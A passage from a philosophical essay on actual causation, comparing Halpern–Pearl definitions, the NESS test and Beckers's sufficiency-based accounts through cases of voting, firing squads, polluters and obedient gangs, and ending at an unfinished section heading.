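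In cases like these, NESS and the modified definition identify the same contributors. Under NESS, each is a cause. Under the modified definition, each is a cause or part of a cause, depending on how many others would also have had to change. The assumption that extra support never prevents the outcome also keeps opponents out of both kinds of set, because a vote against a motion can never help guarantee that it passes, and switching such a vote can never help defeat it.

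### Elections in which a vote against can help

That assumption can fail once there are three candidates. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood devised a case in which 19 people vote and candidate A gets 17 votes, B gets two and C gets none. The candidate with the most votes wins, and nobody wins if there is a tie. If only A and B had been standing, nobody would say that the two votes for B caused A's victory, and they would not be causes under any Halpern–Pearl definition.

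With C on the ballot, the original and updated definitions both count each vote for B as a cause of A's victory. In the contingency where eight of A's supporters vote for C, A still wins 9–2–8. If one of B's supporters also switches to C, the count is 9–1–9 and A no longer wins. The vote for B is decisive in this contingency because it was not cast for C. The stricter clause of the updated definition does not rule this out, because A wins by more if only some of the eight switch.

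Under the modified definition, the votes for B are not even parts of causes. At least eight of A's supporters must change their votes to stop him from winning, since a change by only seven leaves him with ten of the 19 votes. Eight are enough without help from B's supporters, because if they all switch to B, the count is 9–10–0. NESS gives the same result. Ten votes for A guarantee his victory, but nine do not, even together with both votes for B, because the remaining eight voters could also choose B.

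Halpern claims in his 2016 book that the modified definition agrees with the updated one on this election if we treat parts of causes as causes. Beckers points out that this is a mistake, but that Halpern has since suggested a small variation on the example for which the claim is true.

A vote on a ranch is harder for the modified definition. Beckers traces it to Clark Glymour and colleagues. Five people must choose between staying at the campfire and going on a round-up, and they follow a complicated rule:

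- If members 1 and 2 agree, the group does what they choose.
- If members 2 to 5 agree and member 1 disagrees with them, the group does what member 1 chooses.
- Otherwise the majority decides.

Members 1 and 2 vote for the round-up and members 3, 4 and 5 for the campfire, so the group goes on the round-up.

If member 1 had voted for the campfire, the majority would have decided, and the campfire would have won 4–1. Her vote is therefore a cause by itself. If member 2 alone had switched, members 2 to 5 would have agreed, and the round-up would still have won under the second clause. If members 2 and 3 had both switched, neither special clause would have applied, and the campfire would have won 3–2. Neither switch alone would have changed the outcome, so the votes of members 2 and 3 are a joint cause of the round-up. The same is true of the votes of members 2 and 4, and of members 2 and 5.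 Under the modified definition, the votes of all three people who voted against the round-up are therefore parts of causes of it.

Under this rule, more support can hurt. If only member 1 votes for the round-up, it wins. If member 3 joins her, it loses.

Halpern and Beckers both think that only the votes of members 1 and 2 are causes. NESS seems to support them, because these two votes together guarantee the round-up and neither does so alone. But member 1's vote for the round-up and the three votes for the campfire form a second minimal sufficient set. Given these four votes, the group goes on the round-up however member 2 votes, because the first clause applies if she votes for the round-up and the second applies if she votes for the campfire. All four votes are necessary for the set to be sufficient. Without member 3's vote for the campfire, for instance, member 2 might have voted for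 the campfire and member 3 for the round-up, and the campfire would have won 3–2.

Whether NESS selects the opponents depends on which events may belong to S. Halpern asks more generally whether S may contain "negative" events, such as a doctor's failure to treat a patient. If S may contain only votes for the round-up, NESS selects only members 1 and 2, which differs from the result of the modified definition. If S may contain any actual vote, both tests select all five members. The argument in the proof still works for this rule, provided that votes on both sides can belong to the sets.

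### Two polluters and the division of quantities

Contributions that can vary in amount raise another difficulty. Suppose one company releases 100 kg of a chemical into a river, another releases 60 kg, and the fish die. Assume for now that each company could only have released its whole amount or nothing.

If it takes 120 kg to kill the fish, both releases were necessary and each is a but-for cause. If it takes 50 kg, either release was enough, and the companies are like two marksmen. If it takes 80 kg, only the larger release was enough on its own. It is then the only minimal sufficient set and the only minimal blocking set, so the smaller polluter is neither a cause nor part of one. Oddly, the smaller release of 60 kg is a cause or part of one when the chemical is weak or strong, but not when its strength is in between.

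Halpern discusses a case of Wright's with the same structure, in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. Wright divides the larger quantity. In the river case, 20 of the 100 kg are a lethal dose when combined with the other company's 60 kg, but not without it. Those 20 kg did enter the river, so the set contains only things that happened, and the smaller release passes the NESS test. With Wright's numbers, any portion of the larger discharge from 1 to 13 units works.

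Halpern thinks that whether we may divide the larger discharge should depend on what the first defendant could have done. If the first defendant could only press a switch that released 15 units or none, the model should contain only those two values, and the second defendant's discharge is not a cause. If the first defendant could control the amount, the model should include the values in between. The second discharge is then a cause under the updated definition, because if the first defendant had released four units, the injury would have depended on the second defendant's 13.

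Under the modified definition, these extra options make no difference. The fish would have lived if the larger company had released nothing, so its release is a cause by itself. The smaller company's release is not a cause, just as Jane's half dose of poison was not a cause alongside Julie's full dose.

The result changes if the larger company emptied ten barrels of 10 kg each and could have kept back any of them, because there are then eleven acts instead of two. Withholding the smaller company's 60 kg and three of the barrels would have let only 70 kg into the river. Withholding the 60 kg and only two barrels would still have let in 80 kg, and withholding three barrels but not the 60 kg would have let in 130 kg. The smaller release and any three barrels are therefore a joint cause. The proof shows that when the portions are separate acts, the two tests must give the same answer about who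 was involved. They differ only when someone divides a single act into portions that nobody chose separately, which Wright's device permits and the modified definition does not.

### What it means for a set to be sufficient

So far, "sufficient" has meant that a set guarantees the outcome whatever the other contributors do. Wright's test doesn't define the word exactly, which is Halpern's main objection to it. He illustrates the problem with another of Wright's cases. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison takes effect. David's shot, not the poison, caused her death. Yet the poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for her death, while the drinking alone does not, so Claire's act appears to pass the test.

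Wright replies that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern agrees that this is the crucial fact but does not see how the NESS test can include it. Given that Pamela drank poisoned tea, she dies whether or not she is alive when the poison acts, so the set of conditions is sufficient without it. If we do add conditions, it is unclear where to stop, since we could also add that Pamela was not immune to the poison and that nobody gave her an antidote in time. Halpern concludes that a proper definition of sufficiency would need something like structural equations. He mentions that Baldwin and Neufeld claimed in 2003 that causal models could formalise NESS, but seem to have withdrawn the claim a year later.

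Beckers takes up this task by distinguishing several kinds of sufficiency:

- Acts are directly sufficient for an outcome if they guarantee it whatever values all the other variables take.
- They are strongly sufficient if they guarantee it through a network of intermediate variables, whatever values the variables outside the network take.
- They are weakly sufficient if the outcome occurs when we set the acts to the given values and leave all the other variables to their own equations.

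We can require each of these to hold in every context or only in the actual one, which makes six notions of sufficiency. An act can also be necessary in two senses. The set may stop being sufficient when the act takes some other value, or when we remove the act and leave its value unspecified. Combining the six notions of sufficiency with the two senses of necessity gives twelve definitions of actual cause.

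Beckers proves that one of the twelve definitions, the one that uses weak sufficiency in the actual context and the first reading of "necessary", is equivalent to the modified definition. Setting variables to their actual values changes nothing, so any set of actual facts is weakly sufficient in the actual context, and the sufficiency half of the definition is always true. The other half requires that the outcome not occur when the candidate acts change and some other variables stay frozen, which is AC2(aᵐ).

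Beckers regards this as a better argument for the modified definition than its record on examples, since neither of the older definitions is equivalent to any of the twelve. But the notion of sufficiency involved is very undemanding. In the 9–2 vote, four votes in favour are weakly sufficient in the actual context only because five other people also voted in favour. By that standard, one vote or even no votes would also be sufficient. The sufficiency condition therefore excludes no set of votes in favour, and the joint causes are blocking sets because of the necessity condition.

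Beckers prefers a definition that combines strong sufficiency with the first reading of "necessary". Roughly, an act is a cause if, together with some other actual facts, it guarantees the outcome through a network, and some alternative to the act would not have guaranteed it through any part of that network. When an act affects the outcome only directly, direct sufficiency can replace strong sufficiency. Each marksman's shot is then a cause by itself, and so is each vote in the 11–0 win, for the same reasons as under NESS. The definition also handles preemption. Suzy's throw guarantees that her rock hits, and the hit guarantees that the window breaks. Billy's throw would lead to a hit only if Suzy's rock missed, and it did not miss.

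The ranch vote does not favour either definition, though Beckers claims it as a further advantage of his. He reports that his definition counts only members 1 and 2 as causes, but it counts member 3's vote for the campfire as well. The votes of members 1, 3, 4 and 5 guarantee the round-up whatever member 2 does, and they would no longer guarantee it if member 3 had voted for the round-up. Beckers and Halpern both think member 3's vote should not count as a cause.

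The two definitions differ when one contributor's act depends on another's. Rosenberg and Glymour describe a gang whose leader orders the others to join him in shooting someone, and every bullet is lethal. If the leader had not acted, nobody would have fired, so under the modified definition his act is a cause by itself. A follower's shot is not a cause by itself, since the other bullets would have killed the victim. Nor is it part of a joint cause with the leader's act, because minimality rules out adding acts to one that is already a cause by itself. Beckers's definition counts the follower's shot as a cause because the bullet was enough to kill, and it would do the same if the follower had decided independently.

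Beckers finds a similar instability in the case where A loads B's gun. This time B fires it, C fires his own gun, and each shot is lethal. If B and C decide independently, the modified definition makes A's loading the gun part of a joint cause. If B fires because C does, the loading is not part of a cause, because B would not have fired if C hadn't, which makes C's act a cause by itself. If C fires because B does, the loading is part of a cause again. Under Beckers's definition, the loading is simply a cause whenever B fires. That answer seems better here, because the gun A loaded killed the prisoner as much as C's did in all three versions.

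### Leaving the outcome open and adding one act

The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have tried to define actual cause without asking what would have happened had the act not occurred, and have proposed seven definitions in seven papers. To apply the latest, from 2025, one starts with a description of the situation that leaves open whether the act and the outcome occur, then adds the act and checks whether the outcome follows.

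Suppose two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment. We keep the equation under which either bullet kills, and set aside the information that the soldiers fired and that the prisoner died. We have to set aside both shots because either one implies the death. If we then add back the first soldier's shot, the death follows, so that shot is a cause. The same is true of the second soldier's shot. Like NESS, and unlike the modified definition, this approach counts each soldier as a cause by himself.

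Andreas and Günther call this account "factual difference-making" and present it as an alternative to counterfactual accounts and to regularity accounts, which look for minimally sufficient conditions given the laws. In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) proves that it is equivalent to one of Andreas and Günther's own regularity accounts, and also to a version that supposes the act did not occur and checks whether the outcome still follows. The case of the soldiers illustrates why. Once we set the second shot aside, supposing that the first soldier fired settles that the prisoner died, while supposing that he did not fire leaves this open. Both ways of testing the first shot depend on ignoring the second.

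Under the definition, we may set a fact aside only if it is more deviant, or less normal, than its opposite, unless it lies causally upstream or downstream of the act. Andreas and Günther usually treat events as more deviant than omissions, and in some cases they treat an act as deviant because it violates a moral norm. A soldier's shot counts as deviant, so we may set it aside. The same restriction implies that a bodyguard who puts an antidote in the coffee of someone nobody has poisoned does not cause that person's survival. Refraining from murder is normal, so we may not set aside the assassin's restraint, which already ensures that the intended victim survives.

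But the same restriction gives strange results when people do what they ought to do. Beckers imagines a trainee surgeon who operates on a patient and saves his life, while her supervisor stands ready to operate if she loses her nerve. The supervisor has a duty to stand ready, so we may not set her readiness aside, and the trainee's operation does not count as a cause of the patient's survival. Beckers presents this as a case of preemption, but the reasoning also applies to symmetric overdetermination. Suppose two doctors each have a duty to give a patient a drug, both do so at once, and either dose alone would have saved him. Under the restriction, we may not set either dose aside, so neither doctor's act is a cause of his survival, although two soldiers who wrongfully shoot a prisoner are each a cause of his death.

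## How the choice of variables changes the verdict

The marksmen and the committee members act independently of one another, and each has a separate variable. If we change either of these features, what was part of a joint cause can become a cause by itself under the modified definition, or neither a cause nor part of one, even though the same people fire and the same victim dies.

### An obedient gang

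The modified definition leaves the followers out of the causes in Rosenberg and Glymour's case of the gang whose leader orders the others to join him in shooting someone. To see exactly where they drop out, suppose there is only one follower and either bullet is enough to kill. Let G be 1 if the leader shoots, F be 1 if the follower shoots, and D be 1 if the victim dies. The follower shoots exactly when the leader does, so the equations are:

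F = G

D = max(G, F)

In the actual context, all three variables have the value 1. The equation for D is the same as in the case of two marksmen. Only the equation for F is new, because the follower's shot depends on the leader's, while the second marksman's shot depended on outside factors.

We can apply the modified definition to each shot and then to the pair:

1. Set G to 0. The follower then doesn't shoot either, so D = max(0, 0) = 0 and the victim lives. The leader's shot is a but-for cause, and therefore a cause by itself.
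2. Set F to 0. The leader still shoots, so D = max(1, 0) = 1. Freezing G at its actual value changes nothing, since that value is 1. The follower's shot fails AC2(aᵐ).
3. Set both to 0. The victim lives, so the pair satisfies AC2(aᵐ). But the leader's shot already does so alone, and AC3 therefore excludes the pair.

Adding more followers doesn't change the verdict, because the victim would have survived if the leader hadn't fired, and only then.

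Under the updated definition, we may test the follower's shot by supposing that the leader did not shoot. The victim then dies if the follower shoots and lives otherwise. If we leave the leader's shot as it was, the victim still dies, so the stricter clause AC2(bᵘ) holds too. Both shots are therefore causes, as they are under the original definition.

If the follower had made up his own mind, his shot would have been part of a joint cause under the modified definition. Rosenberg and Glymour call the actual verdict, that his shot was not part of a cause, "morally intolerable", and ask what a court in The Hague should do with subordinates who were sure to obey. They assume that people can be responsible for a death only if they helped to cause it, and they take it as obvious that the followers share the responsibility. They conclude that we should reject any theory that doesn't count the followers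 as causes, unless someone can offer a plausible general principle that separates responsibility from causation.

They also report that Halpern accepts the verdict, but what he accepted was the result for the abstract structure, which the review presents before it introduces the gang. Rosenberg and Glymour think the result is correct for machines. Suppose one component jams in the "on" position and switches on a second, and either is enough to keep the machine running. An engineer who wants to stop the machine should replace the jammed component, which is the root cause of the fault, and can leave the other alone. That is good advice about repairs, but a jury wants to know who took part in the killing, which a list of the fewest things to repair does not show.

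Rosenberg and Glymour argue that the problem remains even if followers are only likely, not certain, to obey. Halpern handles chance by splitting a case into versions in which nothing is left to chance, judging each version separately, and weighting the results by their probabilities. Suppose the follower obeys with probability p. In the versions where he obeys, the equations are the same as before, and his shot is not part of a cause. In the others he doesn't shoot, and his holding fire is not a cause of the death either. The probability that what he did was a cause is therefore zero, whatever p is.

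This calculation assumes that the follower would never have fired without the leader. Suppose instead that one in five of the followers who shot would have done so anyway. In those cases F does not depend on G, and the two shots are a joint cause, so the probability that a given follower's shot was part of a cause is 1/5. Whether his shot was part of a cause would then depend entirely on what he would have done if the leader had stayed at home. That seems irrelevant to whether his bullet helped to kill the victim, though it may reveal something about his character.

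Rosenberg and Glymour go through several of Halpern's proposals for using information about what is normal, and find that none clearly restores the follower's shot as a cause either. One proposal, familiar from the example of the bodyguard's antidote, requires an imagined world to be at least as normal as the actual one. To show that the two shots are a joint cause, we would have to consider a world in which nobody shoots. But the same world shows that the leader's shot is a cause by itself, so if the requirement lets us consider that world, AC3 excludes the pair.

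Beckers thinks the gang looks very much like a standard case of overdetermination, and he points out that the modified definition is the only one in his comparison that leaves the follower out. He allows that some readers may not share the moral judgment, but the instability he finds when A loads B's gun also appears in versions where B never fires it and C shoots the prisoner. The loading is not part of a cause if B and C decide independently, but it is if C shoots only because B does not. In the second version, the prisoner would have lived if A had left the gun empty and B had pulled the trigger, because C would not have shot. The loading and B's decision not to fire are therefore a joint cause of the death.

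### A commander who does not shoot

The original firing squad also had someone giving orders. But the officer's order was the exogenous variable U, and the Halpern–Pearl definitions allow only endogenous variables to be causes. To test his order, we have to bring it into the model. Let O be 1 if the officer gives the order, and suppose that he has two soldiers and no rifle:

F1 = O, F2 = O

D = max(F1, F2)

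The order is a cause by itself, because without it neither soldier would have fired and the prisoner would have lived. If only one soldier had refused, the other would still have killed the prisoner. If both had refused, the prisoner would have lived despite the order. The two shots together therefore satisfy AC2(aᵐ), and AC3 does not exclude them, because neither shot satisfies AC2(aᵐ) alone and the pair does not include the order. The modified definition thus counts the order as one cause of the death and the two shots together as another. For the full squad, the causes are the order and all ten shots together.

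These soldiers are as obedient as the gang member, so obedience alone does not explain why he drops out. The difference is that the gang leader fires a lethal bullet himself. The officer's soldiers could have saved the prisoner by refusing together, whatever the officer did. The gang's followers could not have saved their victim without stopping the leader's shot, and in the model, stopping his shot stops everyone else's. As a result, if an officer picks up a rifle and his men fire exactly when he does, the extra bullet removes all of them from the causes of the death. (The same issue arises with an AI agent that directs others and may also do some of the harmful work itself.)

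Rosenberg and Glymour's model also leaves out part of their story. The leader gives an order and fires a shot, but the model has a single variable for both. Suppose we separate them, so that O is the order, the leader shoots if he has given it, and the follower obeys it:

G = O, F = O

D = max(G, F)

The order is now a cause by itself, and the two shots are a joint cause, as with the two soldiers, so the follower is again part of a cause. He is also part of one if the leader decides separately whether to give the order and whether to shoot, because the victim would then have lived if neither man had fired, but would still have died if only one had held back.

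So the modified definition doesn't have to exclude a follower who obeys an order. It still excludes one who fires because he sees the leader fire, since stopping the leader's shot would also stop the follower's. This answers part of the objection, but it is hard to believe that a follower's share in a killing depends on whether he was responding to the leader's order or to the leader's shot.

Leaving one contributor's act outside the model can even keep another's from counting as a cause. Beckers gives the equation Y = X or U, where U is exogenous and both X and U have the value 1. X could be the first marksman's shot and U the second's. None of the three definitions makes X a cause or even part of one, because none of them lets us suppose that an exogenous variable had a different value. Beckers's remedy is to give the outside factor its own endogenous variable. Any contributor whose act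 we might want to imagine being different therefore needs one.

### Variables for how the outcome came about

The models of the gang and the commander differ in how one person's act depends on another's. We can also change the verdict by adding variables for the way in which the outcome came about, while the original acts remain independent. Halpern does this with the forest fire in which either the lightning or the dropped match would have been enough. In the simple model, FF = max(L, MD), and the lightning and the match are a joint cause. He adds three variables:

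- "Lightning only" is 1 if lightning strikes and nobody drops a match.
- "Match only" is 1 if someone drops a match and no lightning strikes.
- "Both" is 1 if both happen.

The forest burns if any of the three variables is 1. In the actual context, "both" is 1 and the other two are 0.

To test whether the lightning is a cause, we freeze "match only" at 0 and suppose that no lightning struck. "Both" then becomes 0, "lightning only" stays at 0, and there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause by itself under the modified definition. If we freeze "lightning only" instead, the same reasoning shows that the match is also a cause by itself. Without the three new variables, each was only part of a cause.

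Now suppose we add only "match only", so that the forest burns if lightning strikes or "match only" is 1. We can still show that the lightning is a cause by freezing this variable at 0. But if nobody had dropped the match, the lightning would still have started the fire, and freezing "match only" would not prevent it, so the match is not a cause. It is not part of a joint cause either, because the lightning is a cause by itself. Halpern notes that all three definitions agree about this model. By symmetry, if we add only "lightning only", the match is a cause and the lightning is not.

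| Variables added | Lightning, modified definition | Match, modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| None | Part of a joint cause | Part of a joint cause |
| All three | Cause by itself | Cause by itself |
| "Match only" | Cause by itself | Not part of any cause |
| "Lightning only" | Not part of any cause | Cause by itself |

Adding just the variable "match only" turns symmetric overdetermination into preemption. The resulting model has the same form as the model of Suzy and Billy, with "match only" in place of "Billy's rock hits".

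Other added variables leave the contributors' status unchanged. Suppose that a machine counts the committee's votes. Let T be the total it records:

T = V1 + V2 + … + V11

P = 1 if T ≥ 6, and P = 0 otherwise.

In the 11–0 vote, T is 11. If the first member switches, T falls to 10 and the motion still passes. T is the only variable we have added, and freezing it at 11 does not make any single vote a cause by itself, because the motion then passes however anyone votes. We still have to change six votes to bring the total down to five, so each vote is still only part of a joint cause, and all 462 groups of six remain causes. The recorded total is also a cause, and it is one by itself, since the motion would have failed if the machine had recorded five votes.

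Freezing "match only" has a different effect from freezing T because the two variables lie in different places in the model. "Match only" represents the route by which the match would have burnt the forest without the lightning. Freezing it blocks that route but leaves the lightning's route open. Every vote affects the result through T, so freezing T blocks the vote we are testing along with all the others.

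The verdict changes with a machine that reads the ballots in order and stops once it has found six votes in favour, leaving ballots 7 to 11 unread. We add a variable for whether it reads each ballot and freeze those five as unread. If any one of the first six members had voted against, the machine would then have found only five votes in favour, so each of the first six votes is a cause by itself. The other five are not even parts of causes, because defeating the motion always requires changing one of the first six votes, and that one change is enough when the later ballots are frozen as unread.

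### Choosing a culprit

Someone who wants to blame a particular person could exploit this. In the case of the ten marksmen, they could add a variable R, which is 1 if the first man does not fire and the others kill the prisoner. The prisoner dies if the first man fires or R is 1, so every combination of shots leads to the same result as before. But R is actually 0, and if we hold it there, the prisoner's death depends on the first man's shot, which makes him the only cause. A similar variable could make any of the other nine the only cause instead.

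Halpern defends this sensitivity as a feature of the modified definition. He argues that including variables for the mechanism suggests that we care about it. Without the lightning, the forest would still have burnt, but in a different way. If we care only about whether the fire was due to lightning, we will add only the "match only" variable, and the match will make no difference to the answer. He allows that the variables might instead represent another feature, such as the fire's intensity.

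His best support comes from cases where the extra variables represent a real difference between two mechanisms. In an example from the philosopher Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and the lamp lights if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, while B and C are both at −1. The lamp is on because B and C match, so A seems irrelevant. Now suppose the lamp works differently and lights if at least one position is unoccupied. The lamp lights in exactly the same cases under both rules, since three switches can fill all three positions only if no two of them match.

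Under the second rule, though, the lamp is on because position 0 is empty, and A helps to keep it empty. The modified definition counts A's position as a cause if we add a variable for whether each position is empty. If we then move A to 0 while holding "position 1 is empty" at its actual value, false, the lamp goes out. Halpern argues that a model with only the switches and the lamp cannot represent the difference between these two devices.

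Extra variables also help with the ranch vote, in which members 1 and 2 voted for the round-up and won, yet the modified definition made the three votes for the campfire parts of causes. Halpern adds variables for which clause of the voting rule decides the outcome. The group went on the round-up because members 1 and 2 agreed. If we hold the clause about a lone dissenter inactive, as it actually was, and member 2 switches her vote, the majority decides and chooses the campfire. Her vote is then a cause by itself, as member 1's already was, and the three votes for the campfire are no longer parts of causes.

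These examples do not justify R. We can build the second kind of lamp, and a ballot machine either stops at six or it doesn't. Nothing in the execution corresponds to R. To freeze it at 0 while the first man holds his fire, we have to suppose that nine lethal bullets hit the prisoner and fail to kill him. Whether "match only" is justified also depends on whether it stands for a physical process. If it does, such as flames from the match reaching trees that the lightning has not already burnt, we can imagine someone interrupting that process. If it is merely a label for a match without lightning, we cannot coherently suppose that there was a match and no lightning but that "match only" was false. We can reasonably choose variables according to what we care about, as long as each one stands for a real process.

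Sometimes we can express our interests in the description of the outcome instead. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, describe two clients, Alice and Bob, who each send a request to write a file to a server, with Alice's arriving first. What the server ends up with depends on its policy:

- If the first write locks the file, the server has Alice's version, and only her request is a but-for cause of that.
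- If later writes replace earlier ones, the server has Bob's version, and only his request is a but-for cause.
- If the server merges the two, it has a combined version, and each request is a but-for cause.

If we ask only why the server has any file, either request was enough under every policy, and the two are a joint cause under the modified definition. The different answers here are to different questions, so they don't conflict. With the forest fire, by contrast, we always ask why the forest burnt.

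Lee and Bareinboim also argue that changing the definition cannot remove the need for such choices. Suppose a switch sends current through one of two circuits, and either circuit turns on a light. The light is on if the switch is up or if it is not. Now suppose Billy throws a rock at a window exactly when Suzy does not. The window breaks if Suzy throws or if she does not, so the equation has the same form. People usually deny that the switch's position caused the light to be on, but say that Suzy's throw broke the window. A definition applied to the equation alone has to treat the two cases the same way. Lee and Bareinboim think structural models have the advantage of making the choice of detail "explicit and scrutinizable". The first marksman's lawyer can therefore object to R, but still needs a reason for leaving it out.

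McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, observes that most of the literature concerns how to read causes off a suitable model, and much less of it concerns what makes a model suitable. One proposal comes from Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*. He wants a theory to give the same verdict in every correct model that includes both the candidate cause and the effect. In particular, the verdict should survive if we remove an inessential variable. An endogenous variable is inessential if it meets three conditions:

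- It depends directly on just one other variable and directly affects at most one.
- The variable it depends on does not also directly affect the one it affects.
- When we remove it and link its neighbours directly, each remaining equation can still produce every value of its variable.

The obedient gang shows that the modified definition fails this test if we count parts of causes as causes. In the model with a separate order, the leader's shot G depends only on the order and affects only the death, and the order affects the death only through the shots. So G is inessential. Removing it gives the equations F = O and D = max(O, F), which is our original model with O in place of G. The follower was part of a joint cause before we removed G, but not of any cause afterwards. The updated definition counts him as a cause in both models.

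Gallow finds a similar problem in preemption. The usual way to show that Suzy broke the window is to hold fixed a variable for the backup, but in some models that variable is inessential, and removing it leaves nothing to hold fixed. In his draft, Gallow claims that no existing theory based on causal models meets his demand. In the published version, *A model-invariant theory of causation* (Gallow 2021), he contrasts his theory only with most of its predecessors.

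Halpern's "match only" is not inessential in this sense, because it depends on both the lightning and the match, so Gallow's rule for removing variables does not settle whether to include it. But his broader demand that correct models agree about whether the match was a cause still applies. Gallow says that a bare "or" equation is an incorrect model of preemption, because it represents the two events as leading to the outcome along separate paths when one path cut off the other. By the same reasoning, the models with and without "match only" cannot both be correct for the same fire. Anyone who adds the variable would have to show that the lightning stopped the match from starting the fire, and being interested only in the lightning would not be enough.

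## Arguments for individual causes and for a collective cause only

People who agree that ten shots were on a par can still disagree about whether the shots were ten causes of the death or one. Philosophers argued about this long before the modified definition appeared. In Schaffer's terms, individualists count each shot as a cause, while collectivists count only the ten together. An individualist may add that the whole is also a cause. Schaffer thinks it is, but he leaves the point open because little depends on it.

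### Who holds each view

According to Schaffer's survey, David Fair, Michael McDermott, Peter Menzies and Phil Dowe found individualism intuitively right. J. L. Mackie, David Lewis and Daniel Hausman thought intuition gave no clear answer and became collectivists because of their theories of causation.

Lewis's reason is the but-for test, which two simultaneous throws pass only as a pair. However, he later extended his theory so that a throw can also count as a cause if most processes intrinsically just like it, in other surroundings, show ordinary dependence. Schaffer points out that this extension favours individualism, because a rock's flight into a window is intrinsically the same whether or not a second rock is beside it, and usually there is no second rock.

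Mackie's 1965 theory uses minimal sufficient conditions, as the NESS test does, but it requires a cause to belong to every minimal sufficient condition that is present, while NESS requires only one. Each marksman's shot fails Mackie's requirement, since any other shot is sufficient without it.

Alvin Goldman raises a difficulty for the collectivist's use of the but-for test in a note to *Why Citizens Should Vote* (1999). Suppose ten people push a car free. If those ten pushings had not occurred, five people might still have pushed, and five would have been enough. A structural model avoids this difficulty because an intervention on a group specifies what each member does instead. But it also changes the collective cause. If freeing the car takes at least five people, the joint causes under the modified definition are groups of six, not all ten.

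Louis Loeb argued in 1974 that we need two concepts, one that counts overdetermining factors individually and one that counts them only collectively. Suppose a man recalls an acquaintance's name at the very moment a friend whispers it to him. He still remembers the name, which requires that his earlier knowledge cause his present knowledge, so that factor has to count individually. But if two assassins shoot a victim at once, Loeb found it "not clear" that either of them killed him. He therefore called the individualist notion a c-condition and kept the word "causation" for the collectivist one. Schaffer replies that an unclear verdict about killing is no evidence for collectivism. Even if neither assassin killed the victim, each may still have caused the death, because causing a death may be necessary but not sufficient for killing.

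Hitchcock, in *Of Humean Bondage* (2003), doubts that there is a single causal relation for a theory to capture. Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, argues that it is sometimes indeterminate whether one thing caused another, and applies this to symmetric overdetermination.

### What we use causes for

Schaffer gives four arguments for individualism. The first starts from the uses we make of causes. We predict outcomes from them, explain outcomes by them, and change outcomes by changing them, and we hold people responsible for the foreseeable effects of what they do. Schaffer's first premise is that any event we can use in all these ways deserves to count as a cause. His second is that we can use each of two simultaneous rocks in these ways:

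- If we know that someone has thrown the first rock accurately and hard enough, we can predict that the window will break.
- "Because she threw a rock at it" explains the breaking, even if we never mention the other rock.
- If she had thrown harder, the window would have broken with more force.
- No judge would accept her plea that she didn't do it.

Hugh Mellor, a collectivist, would reject the second premise. He holds that prediction, explanation and the choice of means all require a cause to raise the chance of its effect. With the second rock on its way, the chance of a broken window was already 1, so the first rock could not raise it. Schaffer answers with a case of preemption, in which a determined vandal with a weak arm throws a rock and so stops a hesitant vandal with a strong arm from throwing. The weak vandal's throw may lower the chance that the window breaks and still break it,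 so a cause need not raise the chance of its effect. Schaffer does concede to Mellor that an individual overdetermining act does not raise the objective chance of the outcome, and in this respect is not a means to it. This concession matters a great deal for deciding whether to throw a rock, or to vote.

The argument is also weaker for votes than for rocks. If we know only that the first committee member voted in favour, we can't predict that the motion will pass, and her vote alone doesn't explain why it passed. She also can't vary the strength of her vote to change how the motion passes. Of the four uses, only responsibility applies to votes without difficulty.

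A collectivist can reply that responsibility does not require individual causation at all. Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, describes two workers in separate rooms of a chemical plant that is about to explode. They can prevent the explosion only if both press their buttons at the same moment. Each independently decides to go on reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. In a second version, there is nobody in the other room, and a machine that should press the second button jams. Sartorio argues as follows:

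1. In the original version, the first worker is responsible for the explosion. Otherwise each worker's wrong would excuse the other's.
2. In the second version, her failure to press the button did not cause the explosion, since the jammed button meant that pressing hers would have achieved nothing.
3. If her failure was not a cause in the second version, it was not a cause in the original version either.
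4. So in the original version she is responsible for an explosion that she did not cause.

Sartorio defends step 2 by comparing the worker with a bystander who lets a child drown, not knowing that sharks would have stopped any rescue. The bystander is to blame for not trying, but her staying on the beach did not cause the death. If it did, Sartorio argues, almost any omission would be a cause of almost anything that came after it.

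In *Voting for Less than the Best*, Ridge (2021) explains Sartorio's alternative principle, that a person can be responsible for an outcome by being partly responsible for something that caused it, such as the two workers' joint failure. A collectivist who accepts this can hold both vandals responsible for the window. But the principle only addresses blame, and considerations of prediction and explanation still favour the individualist view of rocks and bullets.

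### A complete path from act to outcome

Schaffer's second argument concerns the route by which an act leads to an outcome. He proposes that an event c is a cause of an event e if four conditions hold:

- c and e are distinct events, and both occurred.
- c comes before e in the causal order.
- A complete process connects them, with no needed step missing.
- Without c, that process would not have occurred.

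The first, second and fourth conditions deal with known counterexamples. If someone paints a rock purple and someone else throws it at a window, a continuous process runs from the painting to the breaking. But the unpainted rock would have broken the window in much the same way, so the painting fails the fourth condition. A marksman's shot meets all four conditions. His bullet travels from the rifle into the prisoner's body, and that particular process would not have taken place without his shot.

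The collectivist can appeal to a rival generalisation, that an effect normally depends on its causes, and ask why completeness should count for more. Schaffer answers that we already know from preemption cases that dependence is unreliable when causes are redundant. On most recent theories, Suzy's throw was the cause because her rock's path was complete and Billy's was not. The collectivist can still say that this is only a promising programme, since nobody has a finished theory of preemption. Schaffer admits this but thinks the agreement among otherwise different theories makes a strong case. That seems right for bullets. If Suzy's rock is a cause because it completed its path, then each of ten bullets is a cause too, because each completed its own.

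Votes are different because those against a motion also have a complete route to the result. When a motion passes 9–2, the clerk records and tallies the votes on both sides before reading out the result. Schaffer's last condition might exclude the votes against, since the motion would have passed by much the same process without them. But the same is true of any one of the nine votes in favour. If we treat the count as one process, no single vote is essential to it, and if we treat the handling of each ballot as a separate process, the votes against qualify too.

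Schaffer dismisses a mixed view, on which the events are individual causes in some cases and only a collective cause in others, because he sees no principled place to draw the line. But in all his cases, each event was enough on its own to produce the outcome. One could draw a non-arbitrary line between acts that each bring about the outcome by their own route and acts that matter only by adding to a total.

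### Where the group gets its power

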